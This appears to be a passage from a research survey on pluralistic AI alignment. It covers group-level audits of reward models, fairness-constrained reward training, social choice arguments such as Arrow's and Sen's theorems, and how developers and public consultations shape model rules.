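The test data should come from people whose answers were not used in training. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others, whose choices it predicted with 64 per cent accuracy. An average like this can hide errors on the pairs where groups disagree. If a minority agrees with the majority on 80 per cent of pairs, a model that always sides with the majority is 80 per cent accurate for that minority but wrong on every disputed pair. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) therefore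 adds a test set for each country that contains only the comparisons that contradict a global model. Because the global model gets all of these wrong, and some are probably participants' mistakes, the set is more useful for comparing other models with each other.

Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer a response, so the auditor also needs ratings where possible. PRISM includes ratings from 1 to 100. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that people in Community Alignment marked only the best of four responses, so the order of the other three is unknown. Ratings are noisy too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists 44 cases in PRISM where one person rated the same response to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search looked only for differences of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

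Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model with desirable properties may not produce a policy with those properties. In the running example, the standard fit ranks the responses B, A, C. With an even reference policy, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raises group 2's expected utility from 0.57 to 0.82 and lowers group 3's from 0.16 to 0.09. Only a test of the policy can reveal this difference, because the reward model is the same in both cases.

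Refitting the model with different weights helps find the cause of a gap. If a group does badly under one set of weights and well under another, the weights are a likely cause. If it does badly under all of them, the cause may be the responses people compared or the model that training started from. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) sets out one such comparison, between training on all PRISM raters, on a subset that represents the United States, and on panels chosen by sortition, the kind of lottery used for citizens' assemblies.

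### Accuracy, shortfall, gap and worst case

Accuracy describes the reward model. For group $g$, it is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy}_g = P\big(r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-) \mid g\big).$$

The other measures describe the policy. If $u_g(\pi)$ is the group's expected utility under policy $\pi$, then

$$\text{shortfall}_g = \max_{\pi'} u_g(\pi') - u_g(\pi), \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g u_g(\pi) - \min_g u_g(\pi), \qquad \text{worst} = \min_g u_g(\pi).$$

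The shortfall is a group's loss relative to a policy made for that group alone, as in the MaxMin-RLHF theorem. The table adds the other measures and compares several policies.

| Policy | Shortfalls of groups 1, 2, 3 | Gap | Worst | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Always C | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
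| Maximin mixture | 0.47, 0.37, 0.07 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 22% A, 37% B, 41% C | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Which group is worst served can depend on the measure. Under "always A", group 3 has the lowest utility, but group 2 has the largest shortfall. The policy in the last row minimizes the largest shortfall, but it gives group 3 only about half as much utility as the maximin mixture does. Unlike the gap and the worst-group utility, the shortfall doesn't depend on where each group's utility scale has its zero, but all three measures require the groups' utilities to be in a common unit.

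A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still leave one worse off. If the groups compare every pair equally often and always choose what they prefer, the standard fit correctly predicts two thirds of the choices made by groups 1 and 2, and one third of group 3's. Yet the policy that always gives B leaves group 1 with a shortfall of 0.3 and group 2 with none. This can happen because a mistake about the best response lowers accuracy as much as a mistake about two responses the policy never gives.

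A small gap can also be misleading. A chatbot that refused every question would be worth 0 to everyone and so have no gap. Giving C instead would create a gap of 0.1 but make every group better off by at least 0.5. Auditors should therefore report each group's utility alongside the gap.

### Building fairness into the reward model

Researchers have defined fairness in several ways for classifiers, such as models that approve or reject loans. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and also among those who would not. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group, with everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly.

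Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply these ideas to reward models. Their method, FARO, treats each comparison as a prediction. Let $p = \sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and let $Y$ be 1 if the model ranks the chosen response higher and 0 if it does not. $S$ is a sensitive attribute that should not affect the result, such as gender. $U$ is an attribute that may affect it, such as age in a chatbot for schools. Each definition then limits how much an average of $p$ can differ between groups:

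| Definition | Average that must be similar for all groups $i$ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i]$ |
| Equalised odds | $\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i,\, Y=y]$, for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ |
| Counterfactual fairness | $\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i,\, U=k]$, for every value $k$ |

These definitions keep their usual names but have different meanings here. Demographic parity usually compares approval rates, which do not depend on whether decisions were correct. Here it compares $p$, the probability of a correct prediction, so it means that the model predicts every group's choices about equally well. Equalised odds normally depends on a fact about the world, such as whether someone repays, but here it depends on $Y$, the model's success. The last definition involves no causal model, so it amounts to demographic parity within each value of $U$.

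Training adds a penalty for each constraint:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \sum_c \nu_c\, C_c(\theta),$$

where $C_c$ measures how far the model violates constraint $c$. The algorithm alternates between fitting the reward model and adjusting the penalties $\nu_c$, which grow for as long as the violation continues. To save computation, it compares every group with one reference group. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine combined groups, which need 8 comparisons instead of 36. Two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference are within 0.04 of each other.

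Choi and colleagues proved a bound on how far the final model can exceed the permitted differences. One part of the bound shrinks with more rounds of training, and another shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If that group supplies 100 comparisons, the second part is ten times as large as it would be with 10,000. The proof relies on convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

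In the running example, exact demographic parity forces the model to give A, B and C the same score, so it predicts everyone's choices no better than a coin flip. Groups 2 and 3 differ only in how they rank B against C, so parity between them requires equal scores for B and C. Parity with group 1 then requires the same score for A. The model still predicts group 3's choices better than the standard fit did, which gave them an average probability of only 0.40. A looser limit would keep some of the model's accuracy.

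According to another of their theorems, a fairer reward model leads to a policy at least as fair as the one from standard training, apart from a small error. This isn't always true when fairness is measured by the gap in utility. If the reward model scores A, B and C equally, policy training leaves the reference policy unchanged. If that policy gives all three equally often, the gap is 0.50, compared with 0.73 after standard training at $\lambda = 0.1$. But if it gives A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each, the gap is 0.93, compared with 0.88 after standard training.

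The team first tested FARO on predicting employment from US census data. Demographic parity training cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy, while adjusting an ordinary model's decisions afterwards cut it only to 0.026. They then trained reward models on PRISM from three small language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown". The table shows the bias score on those questions, where lower is better.

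| Starting model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on the same questions changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for Gemma and Qwen, and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3. But the team compared FARO with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM training itself. BBQ tests for stereotypes about the people mentioned in a question, so a model could do well on it and still give one group of users responses they dislike.

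### When the groups are too small or badly chosen

Results for small groups are unreliable. If a model predicts 70 per cent of 200 comparisons correctly, the standard error is about 3 percentage points if the comparisons are independent. If four people made 50 comparisons each, and the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 8 points. The auditor should therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling people instead of comparisons.

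Random error also creates gaps between groups, just as it lowers the estimate for the worst-off group under maximin. If a model serves every group equally well and each group's accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, the gap between the highest and lowest results will still average about 7 points with 5 groups and 11 points with 20. To check whether a gap is real, the auditor can use half the people to identify the worst-served group and the other half to measure how badly the model serves it.

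Simulated respondents can't make up for a small number of real ones. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that simulated respondents were too alike, as they were in PRISM-X. Language models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within subgroups of a 2020 US election survey. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that simulation accuracy differed more by party and ideology than by any other demographic feature.

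Even when demographic groups are large, comparing them can miss people the model serves badly. If groups 1, 2 and 3 in the running example each make up the same share of every age group, always giving B has an average utility of 0.63 at every age. An audit by age then finds no gap, although a fifth of the people in each age group get only 0.1. A low $r^2$ from distributional preference learning can be a sign of hidden disagreement like this. With several ratings per person, the auditor can also calculate each individual's shortfall and look at what the worst-served tenth have in common.

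### Audits of reward models

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested eight reward models on 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields. They assumed that experts' abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair model should give each field the same average score. But for every model, the average scores differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

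But these differences may not affect users, because only differences in score between responses to the same prompt influence the policy. Song and colleagues also concluded that better reward models were fairer, because the two models ranked highest on a standard benchmark had the smallest differences between fields relative to their average score. But this ratio depends on the scores' zero point, which is arbitrary. A difference of 1 is 50 per cent of an average of 2, but adding 8 to every score reduces it to 10 per cent.

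A swap test keeps the response fixed and changes only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model gave identical responses systematically higher scores when the prompt described someone as white or male. As with the academic fields, an equal shift for every response would not affect training. But responses also scored higher with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, which rewards the policy for adapting its answers to race or gender. Song and colleagues add that swap tests miss differences in what groups ask about, since people rarely state their race or gender in a prompt.

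*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 reward models and policies, five of them in depth. Leading models preferred sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred sentences that fitted stereotypes about gender and occupation. Averaging the categories gave a bias score near zero because these opposite tendencies cancelled out. Among 24 models with published benchmark scores, higher scores correlated with greater avoidance of racial stereotypes (0.56) but with less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). Some categories were small, with only 78 pairs for religion.

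The wording of a test can affect the result more than the choice of model. One 70-billion-parameter model chose the morally acceptable action in 39 per cent of a set of everyday cases, but in more than 99 per cent after Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to the prompt.

A skew in a reward model may come from the language model it was built on rather than from the annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. The difference remained when the team trained both kinds of model on identical preference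 data, and they traced it to the original language models. Reweighting the annotators may therefore not remove a skew, so an audit should also refit the reward model from a different starting model.

### Whose opinions models express

Related research compares models' opinions with survey answers. It began with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar and colleagues turned questions from a Pew Research Center panel into a test called OpinionQA. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Santurkar's team found that models' answers over-represented some American groups and under-represented others, and another team soon reported similar problems with opinions outside the West.

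In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) extended the method to seven open reward models. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and measured how closely these matched people's answers, with 1 being a perfect match. For all PRISM participants together, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. On OpinionQA, the models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group hardly improved the match.

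The measure favours models that score answers almost equally, though. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two answers. Under the distance Elle used for PRISM, a reward model that scores both answers equally gets a match of 0.91, and one that gives nearly all the probability to the majority's answer gets 0.51. Some of the high scores may therefore come from models that barely distinguish between answers. Such models would also tend to match groups whose members disagree most. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and Elle used one question format in the main experiments.

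*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to 46 policy questions with those of 60,000 respondents to a 2022 survey of American voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side of the scale. The prompt told the models to pretend to be a US voter, so the result may reflect the voter they imitate more than the advice they give. But *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites 2025 work by Röttger and colleagues that found a similar lean in ordinary writing, where models' texts on debated issues were closer to the views of Democrats than of Republicans.

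Zhang and colleagues reported that, for English responses, 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both value scales. This figure measures how many people have values in the range the models cover, not how many like the responses. The models leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-centred values, so an audit in English alone would miss these differences.

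Survey results also depend heavily on the method. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of text, often changed the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available.

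Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found a similar problem with how researchers generate a model's answers. The study compared four models with World Values Survey participants. When Libovický had a Mistral model write out its reasoning and sampled its answers at random, its average squared difference from Americans was 0.022, similar to the difference between some Western countries. When he always took the most probable next word instead, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the two countries furthest apart. The closer match was also misleading because people's answers to different questions are correlated, and the model's correlations differed from people's much more than any two countries' correlations differed from each other.

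Auditors can avoid some of these problems by testing a task that people use models for. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which models summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and on how AI is changing their lives. Participants said whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Some difference is to be expected, because a short summary has to leave something out, but a reader who relied on these summaries would underestimate how much people disagreed.

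## Who chooses the objective, and whether preferences should decide it

An auditor can measure how well a policy serves each group, but someone still has to decide which policy is best. In the running example, A wins under majority rule, B has the highest average utility, and C is the best single response for the worst-off group. The data give no reason to choose one of these objectives over the others.

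### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People often cite Arrow's impossibility theorem as the reason no formula can settle such questions. Under the theorem, only a dictatorship can turn every possible combination of people's rankings into a consistent group ranking while satisfying unanimity and independence. Independence means that the group's ranking of two responses depends only on how people rank those two.

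A short proof by the economist John Geanakoplos starts with a response $b$ that every person ranks either first or last. The group must then rank $b$ first or last too. If it instead ranked $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, everyone could move $c$ above $a$ without changing how they rank $b$ against either one. By independence the group would still rank $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, and therefore $a$ above $c$, but by unanimity it would have to rank $c$ above $a$.

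Suppose everyone starts with $b$ last and moves it to first place, one person at a time. One person's move takes $b$ from last to first in the group's ranking. Now let that person rank $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third, while those who have already moved keep $b$ first and the rest keep it last. Everyone ranks $a$ against $b$ as they did just before the decisive move, so the group puts $a$ above $b$. Everyone ranks $b$ against $c$ as they did just after it, so the group puts $b$ above $c$. The group therefore puts $a$ above $c$, however the others rank those two. Repeating the argument with a different response in place of $b$ shows that the same person decides the group's ranking of every pair.

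A developer can avoid the conclusion of Arrow's theorem by giving up one of its conditions. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual lesson is to relax independence, as the Borda count does. A developer can also accept a rule that works only for some combinations of rankings. For example, majority votes don't form cycles if responses differ only in length and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length. The running example has this structure, with the responses in the order A, B, C, and its majorities rank them consistently in that order. The choice between A, B and C is therefore hard because the objectives differ, not because of Arrow's theorem.

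Using people's utilities instead of only their rankings also avoids Arrow's theorem. Average utility compares A with B using only people's utilities for A and B, so removing C leaves B ahead, unlike under the Borda count. It also respects unanimity and has no dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only rules that use rankings alone, and rankings can't show that group 2 cares more about the choice between A and B than group 1 does. Arrow excluded this information because he thought comparing utilities between people was meaningless. Sen later proved that utilities don't avoid the theorem if they can't be compared between people at all.

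### Does it make universal alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule exists for training an AI system democratically. The conclusion is right, and Mishra sensibly recommends that developers publish the rule they use. But the lack of a unique rule does not make democratic training impossible, since several defensible rules remain.

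Mishra's stronger claim, that RLHF can never align a system with everyone, relies on a theorem Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule for making group decisions can always give at least two people the final say over a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls, and also avoid options that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

In Mishra's illustration, two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). The first annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the final say between 1 and 3. The second ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the final say between 2 and 3. These rankings don't produce a conflict, because choosing statement 2 is consistent with both annotators' rights and with their shared preference for 3 over 1. There would be a conflict if the second annotator's ranking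 were 1, 2, 3. The first annotator's right would then put 3 above 1, the second's would put 2 above 3, and their shared preference would put 1 above 2, so each statement would rank below another.

Sen's theorem is sound, but the conflict it describes arises only when people care about each other's private affairs. A chatbot can give different users different answers, so a developer can let each user decide their own private matters. The result may go against a unanimous preference, but only one that depends on what people want for other people's conversations, and many developers would accept that. Where everyone must share one answer, it can't suit people who want different things, but that is clear without the theorem. Mishra recommends aligning models with specific groups of users, which is close to the personalised methods described earlier.

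### Four proposals for what to aim at

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide the design. Developers already aggregate people's judgements, so they may as well use a rule whose properties they understand. The team expects this to produce fairer systems, wider public acceptance and better answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

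Choosing a rule by its properties means first choosing the properties, and a vote on those would itself need a rule. In practice, this regress may end quickly. People who disagree about outcomes can still agree that copying a response shouldn't change the winner, which is enough to reject the standard fit. But such agreements only narrow the choice. Majority rule and maximin both meet this condition but give different results in the running example.

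A second proposal starts from what people can reasonably claim from a system that affects them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than to discover the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) build on this in *A Matter of Principle*, rejecting two popular targets, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither target gives a system enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither gives enough weight to justifying the system's behaviour to those it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. In the Pell Grant example, poorer students could then argue for a rule that the chatbot mentions financial aid, even though most users would rather skip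 the paragraph.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the principles for deciding what each party can claim should come from fair social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. Existing methods fall well short of that. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to justify morally controversial outputs as either correct or politically legitimate. Gabriel and Keeling could accept this criticism of current practice, but a developer who accepts their theory still has no principles to train on until someone has run a fair process.

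Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target. They want an AI system to meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. They point out that annotators usually judge responses against criteria such as harmlessness instead of reporting what they would want as users, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This view fits the Pell Grant case well, because a good college adviser mentions financial aid even if many clients find it boring.

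But standards can be as controversial as preferences, and people also disagree about how to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial share of preference data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two safety datasets and argues that annotators have too much unsupervised discretion in such cases. When annotators disagree about what a standard requires, pooling their labels raises the same problems as before. A defender of standards can reply that a shared standard at least gives people a common basis for argument, and that some disagreements about it have a right answer. The second point seems true of an adviser's duty to mention aid, but less so of how blunt an assistant should be.

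The fourth proposal covers only controversial topics. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, suggests surveying people on each side of a debate about whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Under Stray's rule, the best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that the same percentage of each side approves. Suppose 80 per cent of one side and 40 per cent of the other approve of one answer, while 65 per cent of both sides approve of a second. Under this rule, the second answer is better, even if the first side is nine times as large and the first answer therefore has more approval overall.

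Taken literally, the demand for equal percentages would also favour the answer with 65 per cent approval on each side over one with 70 and 85 per cent, although both sides like the second answer better. Choosing the answer with the highest approval on its less satisfied side would avoid this and preserve the intent of the proposal.

A more serious worry is false balance. If one side approves only of answers that omit the best evidence against it, the rule rewards leaving that evidence out. Stray would reply that survey respondents judge whether an answer represents people's views fairly, and they can say yes even if they disagree with it. He also presents the rule as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge. Someone must still decide which questions are controversial and which groups count as sides.

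Stray rejects the idea of training a model not to influence political opinions at all, because such a model would be rewarded for hiding good arguments, or even lying, to stop people from changing their minds. Language models do influence political opinions. In an early 2024 experiment that Stray cites, talking to them moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points.

### Which principles people choose

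Experiments can show which principles people endorse when they don't know how they would benefit. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants, based on Rawls's thought experiment. Participants played a game in which group members gathered wood, some from poorer fields than others, and chose whether an AI assistant should raise the group's total or give priority to the worst-off. People who didn't know their own position chose priority for the worst-off more often than people who did, and were also more likely to endorse it on reflection.

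Weidinger and colleagues found that concern for fairness explained participants' choices, while attitudes to risk did not. Rawls had expected people to choose so as to protect themselves against risk, so the result supports his conclusion more than his argument for it.

It also falls well short of support for strict maximin, because "help the worst-off" in the game didn't require huge sacrifices for tiny gains. In experiments in the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew their own share. Most groups chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, and almost none chose maximin. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly added minimum welfare levels to the average. A developer could reasonably take both sets of experiments as evidence that many people want a guaranteed minimum, but neither shows how high it should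 be.

### How developers decide

Companies now combine pooled comparisons with written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model revises its own responses using principles drawn from a written list. Another model then uses some of the principles to judge pairs of responses, and its judgements become training data for the reward model. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, somebody still has to decide who writes the list. The list's wording also affects how much each idea counts. If the developer draws every principle equally often, including the same idea twice doubles its influence.

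Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried opening the list to the public in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed principles on a website called Polis and voted on each other's suggestions. An algorithm sorted participants into opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was, apart from a small correction for groups with few votes, the product of the groups' approval rates:

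$$\text{score} = \prod_g \text{(share of group } g \text{ that agrees)}.$$

This is Nash welfare with equal weight for each group. With two groups, a statement scores 0.64 if 80 per cent of each group accept it, and another scores 0.50 if everybody in the first group and half of the second accept it. If the first group is 70 per cent of participants, the second statement has more supporters overall (85 per cent against 80) but still scores lower.

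The public's list and Anthropic's own overlapped by roughly half. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and that a group from several departments approves them. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Some rules are fixed, but most are defaults that users and developers can override, so people who dislike a default can get different behavior if they know to ask. OpenAI deliberately leaves the details of training out of the Spec, so readers can't learn from it how the company weights annotators or combines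 their labels.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. People and the model disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading.

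The team turned the gaps into proposals in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against participants' explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. The exercise concentrated on participants' shared preferences, so it did little to settle disputes between them. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

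Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, later published participants' ratings, from −10 to +10, of what a good response to each prompt should do or avoid. In the full version, each criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Oddly, this can favour a criterion that only one person rated over one that most of a larger group supported. If ten of 16 people rate a criterion +8 and the other six rate it −8, its average is 2 and its weight is 4. A criterion that only its author saw and rated +10 has a weight of 10. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest averages, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. When 982 people ranked new responses, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI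 offers the scores as a way to study disagreement and does not present them as its own standard.

OpenAI last revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also removes most of the style rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking members of the public where they disagree with the balance. OpenAI is seeking these comments after making its decision, whereas in the 2025 exercise it collected views before revising the text.

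Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He notes that the five values frequently conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show how to handle hard cases. The Spec does forbid the model from privately deciding what a user "really" wants or what society should choose. This leaves the decision to people, but doesn't specify how to combine their views when they disagree.

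### Letting AI represent people

Wider consultation is difficult partly because few people have time to study every rule. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI representatives that interview a person and then argue for that person's views. In an experiment they reported in November 2026, 746 Americans divided a budget between four priorities on AI safety topics. Each participant tried three procedures in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI representative took the participant's place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

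On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single system. On a standard satisfaction questionnaire, representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single system and direct participation. They closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference in fairness was small enough to be due to chance. The 68 per cent is the study's most favourable satisfaction result for representatives. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent using participants' side-by-side comparison of the three procedures, and 40 per cent using the ratings they gave during the discussions.

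"Direct" participation here meant talking to AI agents, so the study didn't test representatives against a discussion among humans. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants split evenly. People's own preferred budgets also moved more after direct discussion (15.4 percentage points on average) than after a representative spoke for them (13.9). Someone who sends a representative has less chance to hear an argument and reconsider.

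Representatives also raise again the question of how much each person counts. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, an agent had more influence on the final budget if its instructions told it to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had the least. Stating a preferred budget in numbers increased influence too, and honest numbers did so more than exaggerated ones. A person with a better model or a pushier prompt could therefore gain influence without having a stronger claim. Four fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

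The budget task also mattered. When agents representing simulated people drafted written policies instead, all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Vague wording can satisfy everyone, even people who would disagree if a fixed budget forced them to choose. For the same reason, public support for a list of broad principles is weak evidence that people would agree on what a model should do when those principles conflict.

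Interviewing the person is probably essential. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an attempt to recreate a 2017 South Korean citizens' poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using agents built from real respondents' survey records. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed, and agents that debated weren't consistently closer to the real panel than agents that reasoned alone.
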